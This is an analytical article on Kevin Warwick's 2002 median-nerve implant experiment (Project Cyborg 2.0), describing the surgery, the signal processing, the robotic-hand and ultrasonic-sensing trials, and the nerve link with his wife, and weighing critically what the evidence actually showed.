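# Kevin Warwick's 2002 nerve implant (Project Cyborg 2.0)

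## The implant, the operation and its effects on the arm

In 2002, the British engineer Kevin Warwick had an array of 100 electrodes implanted in a nerve of his left arm, where it stayed for just over three months. He was then professor of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, at the University of Reading. Wires from the electrodes came out through the skin of his forearm, and his team connected them to a computer that could record signals from the nerve and send small currents into it. Warwick used this link to operate a robotic hand, sense nearby objects through ultrasonic detectors and receive signals from an electrode in his wife's arm. The experiment is called Project Cyborg 2.0 because it followed a simpler implant.

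George Boulos, a doctor, put in that first implant on 24 August 1998. He made a hole in Warwick's upper left arm, pushed in a glass capsule 22 mm long and 4 mm across, and closed the cut with a couple of stitches. The capsule held a radio tag, a microchip with a tiny antenna and no battery. Warwick explains in *Upgrading Humans via Implants* (2008) that a coil of wire carrying a current powers such a tag from a short distance, and the tag then transmits a number. Computers in his department picked up the number and opened doors, switched on lights and played a greeting at the entrance. The capsule touched no nerve, and a tag in his pocket would have opened the same doors. It stayed in for nine days. Warwick wrote in *Cyborg 1.0*, an article for *Wired*, that its purpose was to find out whether information could pass to and from an implant.

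Warwick had two reasons for planning to connect an implant directly to his nervous system in 2002. The first was medical. The University of Reading titled its announcement *Implant to help research into treatment of spinal injuries* (2002), and New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002) also reported the team's hope of helping spinally injured people to move. A spinal injury cuts the brain off from nerves and muscles that may still work, and an array implanted in such a nerve might one day deliver the missing commands. The second reason concerned healthy people. In Times Higher Education's *Don's Diary* (2002), Warwick wrote that he also wanted to try out extra senses and measure the nerve signals that accompany emotions. He had no medical need of an implant, and in *The Diminishing Human-Machine Interface* (2013) he said openly that he had specifically wanted to investigate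 enhancement.

Brian Andrews, a professor in the same department at Reading, co-led the research team. Mark Gasson, the lead researcher, designed and built the interface with colleagues. Peter Kyberd developed the robotic hand, and two other engineers, B. D. Hutt and I. Goodhew, co-authored the papers. Ali Jamous and Brian Gardner of the National Spinal Injuries Centre at Stoke Mandeville Hospital also took part. Warwick put the cost at well over £500,000 and named the technology companies Computer Associates, Tumbleweed Communications and Fujitsu as sponsors. According to the German broadcaster DW's profile *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg*, the British government and the European Commission also funded some of his research.

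In Britain, each implantation needed its own ethical approval. According to Warwick, the hospital authority responsible for the place of surgery had to approve the implantation, and the institution's research and ethics committee approved the research where appropriate. For this implant, those bodies were the authority over the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford and the University of Reading's committee. The national regulator of medical devices was involved only when equipment was meant for many people.

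### The nerve and the electrodes

The median nerve runs down the middle of the forearm and through the wrist into the palm. It contains many thousands of fibres, each an extension of a single nerve cell. Motor fibres carry signals to muscles, and sensory fibres carry signals from skin, muscles and joints towards the brain. The sensory fibres in the median nerve serve the thumb, the index and middle fingers and much of the palm. Most of the branches to the forearm muscles leave the nerve well above the wrist, so an electrode at the wrist sits mainly among sensory fibres, with some motor fibres for small hand muscles, mostly at the base of the thumb. The fibres lie in bundles called fascicles. Each fascicle is wrapped in a tough sheath, the perineurium, which also helps to keep substances in the blood away from the fibres.

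Engineers can record from such a nerve with electrodes placed outside or inside it. A cuff electrode wraps around the nerve and picks up the summed activity of the fibres inside. In their review *On the viability of implantable electrodes for the natural control of artificial limbs*, Ortiz-Catalan, Brånemark and colleagues (2012) report that some cuffs have worked in patients for more than 12 years and that surgeons can remove them with comparatively little harm. Cuffs record less detail than electrodes inside the nerve. Researchers have separated two or three kinds of sensory signal with a single-channel cuff, but the fascicles in the middle of the nerve remain hard to reach.

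When needles enter a fascicle, each tip sits close to a small number of fibres, so different needles can record from or stimulate different fibres. The needles also pierce the perineurium, and Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues judge that this carries a significant risk of nerve injury. Warwick's team hoped to tell one hand movement from another and to send distinct signals back, and needles were better suited to this than a cuff.

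The implant was a Utah array, a type of device that neuroscientists already used in animals. It resembles a very small bed of nails, with ten rows of ten needles on a square of silicon. Each needle is 1.5 mm long and about 0.08 mm thick, with a platinum-coated tip that makes electrical contact with the tissue. Warwick gives the square as 4 mm on a side. Collins, the science reporter of the *New Zealand Herald*, gave 3 mm, a figure that also appears elsewhere. The larger figure is more likely. In *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans*, a later study of amputees with arrays of the same family, the needles are 0.4 mm apart, and at that spacing a row of ten spans 3.6 mm.

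Other groups were preparing to put electrodes of this kind into the brain. In a talk, Warwick (2007) called the arm "a little bit safer" for an experiment, but in his diary entry for the day of the operation he mentioned the possibility of permanent damage to his left hand.

### The operation

Surgery began at 8.30 am on 14 March 2002 at the Radcliffe Infirmary and lasted about two hours. Warwick was under local anaesthetic, and the BBC filmed the operation. Peter Teddy, a consultant neurosurgeon, led it, and Amjad Shad assisted. Collins reported that they had practised on sheep.

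The surgeons made a 4 cm cut at the wrist to reach the nerve and a 2 cm cut 16 cm further up the forearm, and made a tunnel under the skin between the two for the wires. At the wrist they opened the perineurium of the first fascicle they could reach, which they estimated to be 4 mm across. They used a pneumatic tool to insert the array in one rapid blow, because slow pressure tends to dent soft tissue before a hundred needles will go in. The silicon base rested against the fascicle with the needles inside it. The needles were 1.5 mm long, a little over a third of the fascicle's estimated width, so the array had access to only one side of it. The surgeons also laid two platinum-iridium wires in the fluid around the nerve as an electrical reference, since the voltage at a needle can only be measured relative to the voltage somewhere else.

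The wires from the array ran up the inside of the forearm and out through the skin to a terminal pad that hung outside the arm, an arrangement called a percutaneous connection. Accounts differ on how far from the implant the wires emerged. *New Scientist* gave 15 cm, while *The Bionic Connection*, a *Discover* feature (Selim and Drinkell, 2002), gave eight inches (20 cm).

The number of wires set the number of usable electrodes, because each electrode needed its own wire to reach the amplifiers and other circuits outside the body. Selim and Drinkell counted 22 wires. Other accounts give about 20 electrodes, or 25 that the team could use at any one time, and Collins gave a figure of 100 wires, which is hard to reconcile with the others. Two of the 22 wires may have been the reference wires, which would leave 20 for electrodes and reconcile two of the figures, though this is a guess. On any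 of the lower counts, at least three-quarters of the needles were idle at a given moment. *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans* later reported the use of 96 of the 100 needles on each array, so the bottleneck in 2002 was the wiring.

### Removal and the state of the hand

Warwick's arm healed well. When Teddy examined it in the weeks after the operation, the scar at the wrist was closing and there was no infection where the wires came out, the most likely place for one. The array stayed in for 96 days, until 18 June 2002.

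Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003) report in *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* that the implant was removed because of mechanical fatigue in the percutaneous connection. Repeated bending was wearing out this link, which ran through the skin to the equipment outside. Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues list breakage and infection among the usual problems with wires that cross the skin, and they describe how connector problems pushed developers of the Utah array towards a wireless version. Because the cabling ended the experiment, the experiment does not show how much longer the array would have kept working in the nerve. Years later, Warwick told the interviewer of Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick* that some platinum wires were still in his arm, that they "pop up occasionally", and that he pushes them back in.

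Warwick and colleagues report no infection, no loss of feeling or movement that Warwick could perceive while the array was in place, and no measurable lasting defect in tests after its removal. They assessed the hand with the Southampton Hand Assessment Procedure, a set of timed tasks in which a person moves standard objects and does everyday jobs such as turning a key or pouring from a jug. *Invasive neural prosthesis for neural signal detection and nerve stimulation* (Gasson, Hutt and colleagues, 2005) reports that the array, examined under a scanning electron microscope after removal, showed no sign of significant rejection by the body. This does not rule out some tissue growth, which would be normal. Connective tissue also grows around cuff electrodes, where it helps hold the device still.

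In Idiolect's review, *"I, cyborg" Kevin Warwick*, a critic who had heard Warwick lecture on the experiment faulted him for passing over the nerve damage that such implants inevitably cause and for presenting no tests of his own hand's sensitivity and dexterity. The reviewer also asked why electrodes on the skin would not have worked as well. Skin electrodes pick up muscle activity, and commercial prostheses use them to open and close a hand, but they cannot single out a few fibres inside a nerve.

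The complaint about testing may be a fair description of the lecture, but it is wrong about the project, because the team did test the hand and published the results in two journals. The review probably predates those papers, since the reviewer also complains that the cyborg experiments had not been peer reviewed.

The tests answer only part of the objection. With a single volunteer, the results rule out only the most pessimistic prediction, that an array like this is certain to cripple the hand or infect the arm within three months. They give almost no information about how often harm occurs. If the operation injured half of all patients, one volunteer would still have an even chance of being unharmed. The papers also rely on the perceptions of Warwick, who was both the volunteer and the project's leader.

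A test of hand function does not count nerve fibres, and a nerve can lose some without a measurable effect on the hand. Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues cite work in which cuffs destroyed up to 27% of the myelinated fibres beneath them (those with an insulating layer that speeds up signals) soon after implantation, yet the researchers found no loss of strength or control. The fibres later grew back, though not to their former thickness. Warwick could therefore have lost a fair number of fibres to the needles and still have scored normally. The microscope images do not rule this out, because they show the surface of the removed array, not the nerve.

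Finding out what happened inside the nerve would have required cutting out a piece of it, which was out of the question in a healthy man who needed his hand. Animal work from the same period has a similar gap. Branner, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Long-Term Stimulation and Recording With a Penetrating Microelectrode Array*, studied arrays in the sciatic nerves of cats over four to six months and saw no deficits when the animals walked on a treadmill, but this too was a test of function rather than an examination of the tissue. Direct evidence from human tissue came with *A histological analysis of human median and ulnar nerves following implantation* (2016), a study of nerves that had held slanted Utah arrays, which have needles of graded length. Until then the tissue data for those arrays had come from cats and rats. *Foreign Body Reaction to Implanted Biomaterials and Its Impact in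 Nerve Neuroprosthetics* (2021), a review, lists the large degree of trauma and tissue reaction around current Utah arrays among the obstacles to their wide use in patients.

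## Reading and stimulating the nerve, and controlling a robotic hand

The wires that came out of Warwick's forearm ended at a small circuit board, which Selim and Drinkell describe as two inches (5 cm) square. Through it the team could detect activity near an electrode and send in pulses of current that Warwick felt as tingling. The robotic hand and the trial in New York relied on both detection and stimulation, while the wheelchair needed only detection.

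### From the nerve to the computer

Nerve fibres signal with brief electrical impulses. The impulses in any one fibre are all about the same size, so a fibre conveys a stronger signal by firing more often. Each impulse slightly changes the voltage in the fluid around the fibre, and a nearby needle tip can pick up the change, which is typically tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). According to a student's summary of the 2003 paper by Warwick and colleagues, the circuitry amplified each electrode's signal 5,000 times, which would turn 50 microvolts into a quarter of a volt.

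Amplification also enlarges unwanted signals, so the circuitry included a band-pass filter, which kept frequencies between 250 Hz and 7.5 kHz and weakened the rest. According to the same summary, the nerve activity that an electrode picks up lies below 3.5 kHz, well under the filter's upper limit. Mains hum at 50 Hz, slow drifts caused by arm movements and much of the electrical activity of muscles all lie below 250 Hz. Some muscle activity extends higher, and the filter would have let it through.

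The signals then went to a 20-way multiplexer, an electronic switch that selected which electrodes to connect. A converter turned the voltage into 10-bit numbers, which can represent 1,024 levels, and a radio unit on the forearm sent them to a computer. The radio could carry signals from only one or two electrodes at a time, and a rough calculation suggests that its data rate was the limit. Capturing frequencies up to 7.5 kHz takes at least 15,000 samples a second, or 150,000 bits a second for each electrode at 10 bits a sample. Twenty electrodes would have needed 3 million bits a second, which was a lot for a small radio in 2002.

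This limit weakened the main reason for using needles, because a computer has to compare signals from many of them at once to work out which finger is moving, and one or two electrodes give it very little to compare. In the later amputee study, *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans*, the software counted impulses on each chosen electrode in 33-millisecond windows and combined the counts to estimate the positions of several fingers and the wrist.

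Warwick's team used a simpler rule. According to Cotton, Cranny and colleagues (2006), in *Control strategies for a multiple degree of freedom prosthetic hand*, the team applied a threshold to the signals from the array to control the opening and closing of the robotic hand. When Warwick moved his own hand, the activity near the electrode crossed a set level, and the computer treated this as a command. Such a rule can distinguish movement from rest, but it cannot by itself identify which finger moved or how far.

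The amputee study therefore classes the 2002 result as control of one degree of freedom, meaning one independent movement such as opening and closing a hand. Warwick's own descriptions were broader. He said in his talk that the signals could operate "any piece of technology" (Warwick, 2007), which is true, but any reliable switch could also do this.

### From the computer to the nerve

The equipment stimulated the nerve by sending two-phase pulses of current through a needle. The current flowed one way for 200 microseconds, stopped for 100 microseconds and then flowed the other way. The first phase made nearby fibres fire, and the pause gave them time to respond before the current reversed. The second phase removed the charge that the first had delivered, because charge that builds up at a needle tip can corrode the metal and damage tissue.

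The charge in each phase is the current multiplied by the phase's duration. If each phase lasted 200 microseconds, a current of 80 microamps (millionths of an amp) delivered 16 nanocoulombs, and 100 microamps delivered 20. A static shock from a door handle typically carries at least ten times as much. So little charge was enough to stimulate the fibres because the needle tips lay right beside them.

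Warwick felt little below 80 microamps. Between 80 and 100 he felt the pulses reliably, and going above 100 added nothing. This is slightly odd, because a stronger current normally reaches fibres further from the needle and feels stronger. The team therefore had almost no room to convey a signal's strength by varying the current, so they varied the number of pulses per second instead. A firmer grip by the robotic hand produced more frequent pulses. They used the same method for the ultrasonic sensors.

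Warwick told Selim and Drinkell that the sensation was like "a mild electric shock", and Idiolect reports that he felt it in his fingers. Stimulating a nerve in this way usually causes tingling. A natural touch makes different fibres fire at different moments, whereas a pulse of current makes all the fibres within its reach fire together, a pattern the brain can't match to any ordinary experience.

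To test whether Warwick could detect the pulses, the team blindfolded him and ran 100 trials in which they either sent a pulse or did not, and he had to say which. If pulses and blanks were equally common and in random order, someone who felt nothing would get about 50 right by guessing. The standard deviation of that score is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so about 95% of guessers would score between 40 and 60, and only about one in 25,000 would reach 70. A hundred trials are therefore enough to show that someone can feel a pulse, even if they miss many of them. The test does not show that the person can tell a fast train of pulses from a slower one, which the robotic hand required.

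Recognition became accurate only after about six weeks, nearly half the life of the implant. The team offered three explanations, which could all have applied at once: they had to find out which pulses worked best, Warwick's brain had to learn to recognise the pulses, and the contact between the array and the nerve was changing as the tissue healed around the needles. In the abstract of their 2003 paper, Warwick and colleagues favoured the second, writing that the improvement suggested "the subject learned to process the incoming information more effectively". In his 2007 talk, Warwick gave only that explanation, saying that his brain took about six weeks to recognise the signals.

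The improvement alone doesn't show whether the cause was the team's growing skill, a change at the electrode, or learning by Warwick's brain. To rule out their own skill, the team would have had to repeat the same test every week on the same electrode with the same pulses. They would also have had to track the stimulation threshold, the smallest current Warwick could feel. A drop in the threshold would have suggested a change at the electrode, while a steady threshold would have suggested learning. Learning is a reasonable guess because the brain does adapt to unfamiliar signals, as people with cochlear implants show, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

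### Gripping with the robotic hand

The robotic hand came from research that began in the early 1960s with Jim Nightingale, who proposed that a prosthetic hand should control the details of its grip automatically. The user would give only simple instructions, much as a person decides to pick up a cup without thinking about each finger. Researchers at Southampton developed the idea over several decades, and Peter Kyberd brought it to the Reading project.

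Cotton and colleagues describe the control scheme as it normally works, with signals from muscles. The user tenses a muscle to open the hand and relaxes it to let the hand close. The fingers stop when their force sensors detect contact, so the hand first holds an object with the lightest possible touch. A further signal switches on the slip sensors, and the hand then tightens automatically if the object starts to slide. The user can override this and squeeze harder, or let go.

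The hand Warwick used had force and slip sensors in the fingers and palm, and others that measured how far the joints were bent. Kyberd's *Slip detection strategies for automatic grasping in prosthetic hands* describes one Southampton slip sensor, a rubber tube with a tiny microphone fitted through its wall. An object sliding across the tube makes its wall vibrate, and the air inside carries the vibration to the microphone. A beam of light through the same tube can measure force, because pressure flattens the tube and less light gets through.

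In the main experiment, Warwick was blindfolded and had to grip an object with the robotic hand using appropriate force. Readings from the hand's sensors came back to him as pulses in the nerve. This made a closed loop, in which a person controls a device while receiving signals back from it. According to the student's summary, he needed 12 days of practice before he could grip the object normally.

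If the hand's automatic grip could stop at a light touch by itself, a gentle grip might owe more to Kyberd's engineering than to the link to Warwick's nerve. Cotton and colleagues report a comparison from the 2005 paper on the implant that helps separate the two. Warwick tried to grip an object as lightly as possible with sight alone, with the force signals alone, and with both. He gripped most lightly with both, and considerably harder with either one alone. The hand's own controller was presumably the same each time, so the difference must have come from what Warwick saw and felt.

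This is the best evidence that the stimulation was useful as well as noticeable. However, the comparison involved only one person, who led the project and knew which condition he was in. Practice could also have affected the result if the condition with both kinds of feedback came last.

Kyberd later came to doubt this kind of feedback. In his article on slip detection, he accepts that it may help users feel that a prosthesis belongs to them, but sees "little reason to believe it will be successful" as a means of control because of the delays involved. Muscle signals take more than 100 milliseconds to produce a command, and the mechanism can take up to 400 more. A user may take as much as a second to feel an object slip and respond, whereas a natural hand starts adjusting its grip within 60 to 80 milliseconds.

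The objection applies to catching something that is already slipping, where the automatic reflex is clearly better. It applies less to the 2002 task, in which Warwick could close the hand gradually and stop in response to the pulses. A half-second delay makes such a task slower but not impossible.

### From New York to Reading

For the next trial Warwick travelled to Columbia University in New York, while the robotic hand stayed in Reading, about 3,400 miles away. An encrypted internet link connected the two. Henning Schulzrinne and Xiaotao Wu of Columbia worked on the trial and co-authored the paper about it.

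When Warwick moved his hand, signals from his nerve travelled to Reading and moved the robotic hand. The robotic hand's fingertip sensors sent data back to New York, where equipment turned it into pulses in his nerve. The harder the robotic hand gripped, the faster the pulses came. Warwick's task was to apply a particular force to an object on the other side of the Atlantic, and in his talk he said it worked "very, very well".

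REF's *Interfacing brains with machines*, a case study written for the British government's assessment of university research, says that the robot used Warwick's nerve signals to mimic his hand movements. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* gives the example of Warwick squeezing his hand into a fist and the robotic hand doing the same. With a threshold on one or two electrodes, the robotic hand could probably mimic only opening and closing. Warwick told Futures Podcast that he "could also feel what the hand felt", then explained that he received electrical pulses, which increased as the hand gripped harder. He could sense the grip force this way, but not the object's shape or texture.

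The internet added further delay. MIT News (2002) reported on a similar experiment in remote touch, in which the one-way trip between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and London took 150 to 200 milliseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds for a signal to travel from a person's hand to the brain. If the New York link was similar, a command and its feedback took a total of 300 to 400 milliseconds to cross the internet. The mechanism added up to 400 more, so the lag between Warwick closing his hand and feeling the result may have been as long as 0.8 seconds. That would be acceptable for a slow squeeze, but it is a good reason to let the robotic hand respond to slipping on its own.

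Before Warwick's trial, MIT News had reported an experiment in which Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues used signals from monkeys' brains to control a robot arm at MIT over an ordinary internet connection. The signals came from many neurons at once and guided the arm in three dimensions, so the control was much richer than Warwick's. The New York trial added a human subject and sent signals back into the nerve.

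### The wheelchair and other devices

Warwick also steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his hand. A single on-off signal is not enough to choose directly between several directions, so the team used a sequential state machine, which stepped through the possible actions until Warwick's signal stopped it at the one he wanted. The wheelchair was otherwise standard. Many people with severe disabilities already operate computers in a similar way, with a single button or a puff of breath. The method is slow, but it works with any signal a person can produce reliably.

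*Bi-directional human machine interface via direct neural connection* (Gasson, Hutt and colleagues, 2002) also describes using nerve signals to interact with a group of small robots. Another device, a piece of jewellery made by a student at the Royal College of Art and worn by Warwick's wife, changed from blue to red. Warwick said in his talk that it could be set to turn red when he was excited. The idea has some basis, because the median nerve contains fibres that control sweating and blood vessels in the hand, and their activity changes with arousal. But excited people also move their hands more, and the colour change would not show whether these fibres or hand movement had caused it.

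### Where the signals came from

Warwick often said that his brain signals controlled these devices. This would be right if the electrodes were picking up signals from motor fibres, but the array's position makes it doubtful that they picked up signals only from those.

An electrode at the wrist could in principle detect a command to move the thumb across the palm. It could not detect the main commands for making a fist, because those go to forearm muscles and leave the nerve before the wrist. It also could not detect the commands for opening the hand, which reach the muscles that straighten the fingers through a different nerve, the radial. Yet Warwick used opening and closing his hand to control the robotic hand and the wheelchair. In the later amputee study, the surgeons placed arrays in one volunteer's upper arm, partly to get above the branches to the forearm muscles.

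Warwick's healthy hand made it harder to establish the source of any signals the electrodes detected when he made a fist. Some motor signals were probably available, because the thumb muscles take part in that movement. But most of the fibres near the array were sensory, and making a fist also produces many sensory signals as the skin stretches, the fingertips press into the palm and the joints bend. Electrical activity from nearby muscles and slight movements of the wires could also have contributed. Someone who has lost a hand no longer has the skin and joints that produce these sensory signals, so activity that appears when they try to move the missing fingers is much more likely to be motor.

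Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2004) acknowledge in *Thought communication and control* that they used recordings from both motor units and sensory receptors. They could also fairly argue that the source of the signals made no difference to the New York trial, since the robotic hand moved when Warwick wanted it to.

Whether the signal was mainly sensory or motor matters a great deal to the medical purpose of the work. If it was mainly sensory, the robotic hand was responding to the movement of Warwick's real hand, and a glove with a bend sensor would have provided the same information. A paralysed person could not produce that signal at will, and an amputee could not produce it at all. A simple test would have been for a colleague to open and close Warwick's fingers while he kept his hand relaxed. If the signal had still crossed the threshold, sensory signals would have been enough to explain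 the control.

Idiolect objected that electrodes on the skin would have worked as well, and was very probably right about the robotic hand and the wheelchair. Commercial prosthetic hands already used skin electrodes, and Cotton and colleagues describe a controller that could distinguish up to four movements from one pair of muscles. Skin electrodes on the forearm would also have been closer than the implant to the muscles that open and close the hand. As for the wheelchair, Idiolect pointed out that an ordinary hand can steer one without a chip.

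The objection is weaker for the signals going in. An electrode on the skin over the median nerve can also cause tingling in the fingers, and it might have been enough for a single channel that varied only in pulse rate. But it stimulates a large part of the nerve at once, so it is unlikely to produce separate sensations in different parts of the hand. The team also wanted to learn whether a needle array could record from and stimulate a human nerve for months, which they could not have learned with a skin electrode.

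## Ultrasonic sensing and the link between two people's nerves

Warwick judged the force of the robotic hand's grip by the rate of pulses in his nerve. The team also used pulses to give him information that a hand does not normally supply. In one experiment the pulses represented the distance to an object he could not see, and in another they signalled that his wife, Irena, had closed her hand.

### The ultrasonic cap

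The distance signal came from a baseball cap with an ultrasonic transmitter and receiver on its peak. The transmitter sent out sound at 40 kHz, about twice the highest frequency people can hear. Objects in front of Warwick reflected some of it back to the receiver, and the delay gave the distance to the nearest one. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres a second, so an echo from 3 metres away takes about 17 milliseconds to return, and one from 30 cm takes less than 2.

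The equipment converted this distance into a pulse rate and sent it by radio to the unit on Warwick's forearm, which stimulated the nerve through one electrode. When nothing was in range, there were no pulses. Warwick explained in 2008 that the rate rose linearly as an object approached and reached a preset maximum at 30 cm. The useful range was 2 to 3 metres. If the rate started from zero at 3 metres, every 27 cm of approach added a tenth of the maximum. The rate stayed the same at distances under 30 cm, so Warwick could not tell from the pulses whether a wall was 30 cm away or almost touching him.

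The cap supplied only one number, which did not indicate an object's size or shape. To locate an object, Warwick had to turn his head and notice how the pulses changed. A low stool could easily have been outside the beam.

Warwick needed only five or six minutes to learn to use the cap, although he had already spent about six weeks learning to recognise the pulses. The short time is not surprising, because parking sensors use nearly the same code, beeping faster as the car nears a wall, and drivers understand it almost at once.

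With observers present, Warwick walked blindfolded around a cluttered laboratory. He managed this, though more slowly than usual. In another test, a researcher moved a board in front of him while he tried to stay the same distance from it. Warwick said in his 2007 talk that this was not very difficult and that he could judge distances "very accurately", but he did not say how far off he was. Once, the researcher suddenly moved the board fast towards him. Warwick (2020), in *Superhuman Enhancements via Implants*, recalls that this was very frightening, because he could tell that something was coming quickly but not what it was.

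The experiment had only one subject and several other weaknesses. Warwick's accounts mention a blindfold but nothing to block his hearing, and some people can detect a nearby wall from the echo of their footsteps. Moving a board also makes a little noise. The sensors were close to his eyes and pointed where he would normally look, which may have made their signals easier to interpret than signals from sensors on his back.

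A controlled test would have needed earplugs, masking noise, obstacles rearranged before every walk and a suitable comparison. The team could have replayed pulses from an earlier walk, which would have felt the same to Warwick but borne no relation to the obstacles in front of him. Switching off the stimulation would not have worked, because he would have noticed that the pulses were missing. If he hit fewer things with the live pulses, and the person counting the collisions did not know which walks were which, the improvement would have had to come from the cap. Warwick might have realised after a few steps that the pulses were replayed, but that too would have been evidence that he could use the live ones.

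Later researchers ran a stricter test of artificial touch in the same nerve. In *Intraneural stimulation elicits discrimination of textural features by artificial fingertip*, four healthy volunteers had needles in the median nerve while an artificial finger slid over ridged surfaces and converted their texture into pulses. The volunteers had to tell apart surfaces with different ridge spacings without visual or sound cues. They chose from three answers each time, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

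### A new sense or a distance code

Warwick, Gasson and colleagues wrote in *An attempt to extend human sensory capabilities by means of implant technology* (2005) that they aimed to create an additional sense by sending signals to the brain through the nervous system, without using an existing sense. Warwick wrote in 2008 that he experienced the signals as "a new form of sensory input", not as touch or movement, because his brain linked them directly to a nearby object.

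Warwick's description deserves some weight because only he could report what the pulses felt like. People who use a tool for long enough often stop noticing the pressure on their hand and notice what the tool is touching instead. Something similar may have happened with the cap. But Warwick had described the feeling of the pulses as tingling. Although the implant bypassed the skin, the pulses still took the ordinary route for touch to the brain, along fibres that carry sensations from the hand.

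The fright he got from the board is also inconclusive. He may have perceived an approaching object without having to work it out, but a sudden burst of small electric shocks in the arm might startle anyone, whatever the shocks represented. The team could have tested this by telling him that the cap was disconnected and then giving him the same burst. If he had stayed calm, the meaning of the pulses probably caused the original fright. If he had still jumped, the shocks alone would have been enough to explain it.

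The safer conclusion is that Warwick learned to interpret an artificial sensation as a code for distance. The laboratory trial was too short to show whether such a code would come to feel like a separate sense after months of daily use.

Warwick suggested that blind people could use ultrasound in this way as an alternative to sight. For that purpose, though, the implant had no obvious advantage over a vibrating pad on the skin, which could carry the same single number without surgery. In 2008 he accepted that equipment could convert such signals into something a person sees or feels in the ordinary way, and said the team was specifically interested in bypassing the normal senses. That was reasonable to research, but the results would help a blind person only if an implant could eventually carry much more information than a pad.

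### The link with Irena Warwick

The experiment with Irena took place on 10 June 2002, eight days before surgeons removed Warwick's array. He gave the date in Archives of IT's *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), an interview recorded exactly 17 years later. George Boulos, who had implanted Warwick's radio tag in 1998, pushed two very thin needle electrodes through Irena's skin and into a nerve in her left arm. This technique, microneurography, lets researchers record from a nerve without surgery.

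Irena's implant had two needles, compared with a hundred in her husband's, and was meant to last one afternoon. Selim and Drinkell counted three wires coming out just above her wrist. The third may have been an electrical ground. Some accounts make the two implants sound more alike than they were. Collins, in *Couples' nervous system linked by implants in limbs*, describes both sets of electrodes as surgically implanted, and Guinness World Records' *First electronic communication between human nervous systems* also refers to surgery, although it calls Irena's implant simpler.

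When Irena closed her hand or wiggled a finger, a needle picked up the activity in her nerve and passed it to a computer. The computer decoded the activity and sent a signal over the internet to a second computer, which relayed it by radio to the unit on her husband's arm. The unit then sent a pulse into his median nerve, and he felt the familiar tingling. He told Scientific American that each hand movement gave him one pulse. The couple were in the same laboratory, but using the internet showed that they could have been much further apart.

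Accounts differ on whether signals went both ways. Guinness World Records and Selim and Drinkell mention only signals from Irena to her husband. In his 2007 talk, Warwick said that his nerve signals also went to Irena. According to Collins, when her husband lifted a finger, Irena felt as if lightning ran down her palm and into her own finger. A needle stimulating the median nerve could well produce a sensation there, so her description makes it more likely that the link worked in both directions.

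*Superhuman Enhancements via Implants* gives the fullest description of the procedure. Warwick and Irena, whom the article calls only "a volunteer", could not see each other, and each had a group of observers. Only the group around Irena could see when she closed her hand. Warwick shouted "Yes" whenever he felt a pulse, and the observers could check his shouts against her movements. The article reports 100% success in both directions.

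This arrangement was sensible because it could reveal both missed pulses and false alarms, but the number of attempts is missing. If Warwick got ten out of ten, the link could still have been failing about a quarter of the time, because a link with a 26% failure rate has about a 5% chance (0.74 to the power of 10) of succeeding ten times in a row. A hundred successes in a row would put the failure rate below about 3% by the same calculation.

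The 100% figure also comes from an article that Warwick wrote 18 years afterwards. Its numbers may not be exact, because he wrote in it that he took two weeks to recognise the pulses reliably, but said six weeks in a 2007 talk. In the abstract of their 2004 paper, Warwick and colleagues report connecting the nervous systems of two people, but give no number of trials, accuracy figure or signal direction.

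Even so, there is little reason to doubt that the link worked. By June, Warwick had been recognising pulses for weeks, and the main new task was to detect when Irena closed her hand. That required one signal that crossed a threshold, and his own array had already been supplying that kind of signal to control the robotic hand. It is less certain that her signal came purely from her nerve, because a needle can shift when the hand moves and create electrical noise that looks like a response.

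Warwick also recalls feeling two quick pulses as the observers were dispersing after the formal test. Irena later confirmed that she had sent them, and he called it a secret message. This is only an anecdote, but a rather good one, because he was not waiting for a signal.

### How much information a pulse carries

A signal with two possible states, pulse or no pulse, can carry at most one bit each time. If Irena had chosen once a second whether to close her hand or leave it open, she would have needed five seconds to send each letter, because choosing one of 26 letters takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. That is 12 letters a minute, compared with about 100 for a telegraph operator sending Morse code at 20 words a minute.

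Mistakes would reduce this further. If one signal in ten came through wrongly, with pulses and blanks equally likely to go wrong, each could carry at most 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits. The couple would have had to repeat signals or add checks, and a letter would have taken at least nine seconds on average.

These figures describe what the link could have carried with an agreed code. In the test, a pulse meant only that Irena had closed her hand. She could have sent the same message by pressing a button connected to her husband's implant, and he could have received it from a buzzer in his pocket. The test was new because the message left one nerve and entered another through electrodes.

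In *Why I'm not impressed with Professor Cyborg*, a BBC column published that August, Green (2002) accepted that the couple had achieved a primitive kind of Morse code, but pointed out that this was far from the emotions, mental states and sexual arousal that Warwick had earlier predicted they might exchange. He also asked why Warwick thought that motor nerves in the arm controlled moods. An electrode in the arm might detect that someone was excited, which was the idea behind the colour-changing jewellery, but it could not show what they were excited about. Nor would a pulse in another person's nerve make that person feel the same excitement.

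### Brain to brain

Warwick described the link differently over the years. In the 2004 abstract, he and his colleagues called it "a first step towards thought communication", which would require both people to have implants in the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). In 2006 he went further, calling it "the world's first purely electronic communication from brain to brain", as quoted by Tucker in *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield*. In his 2008 article, he said that the work had already enabled a basic form of thought communication.

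Giulio Ruffini, who worked on a later brain-to-brain experiment, told Tucker that the 2002 link did not qualify as brain-to-brain communication, because the signal passed through the peripheral nerves (those outside the brain and spinal cord) and the hand served as an intermediary. This seems right, since nobody would call it brain-to-brain communication when Irena squeezes her husband's hand, though a command also leaves her brain through a nerve and a sensation reaches his brain through another. The 2002 equipment replaced the contact between their hands with electronics, but the signal still travelled through the nerves on either side.

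The hand may have been even more involved than Ruffini's objection requires. Like her husband's array, Irena's needle may have recorded mainly sensory activity. If so, the signal began only once her brain's command had made her hand move.

Warwick himself later used a stricter definition. In the 2019 interview, he said that he and his colleagues had linked two nervous systems and that the next step was to do it brain to brain, "which we haven't yet done".

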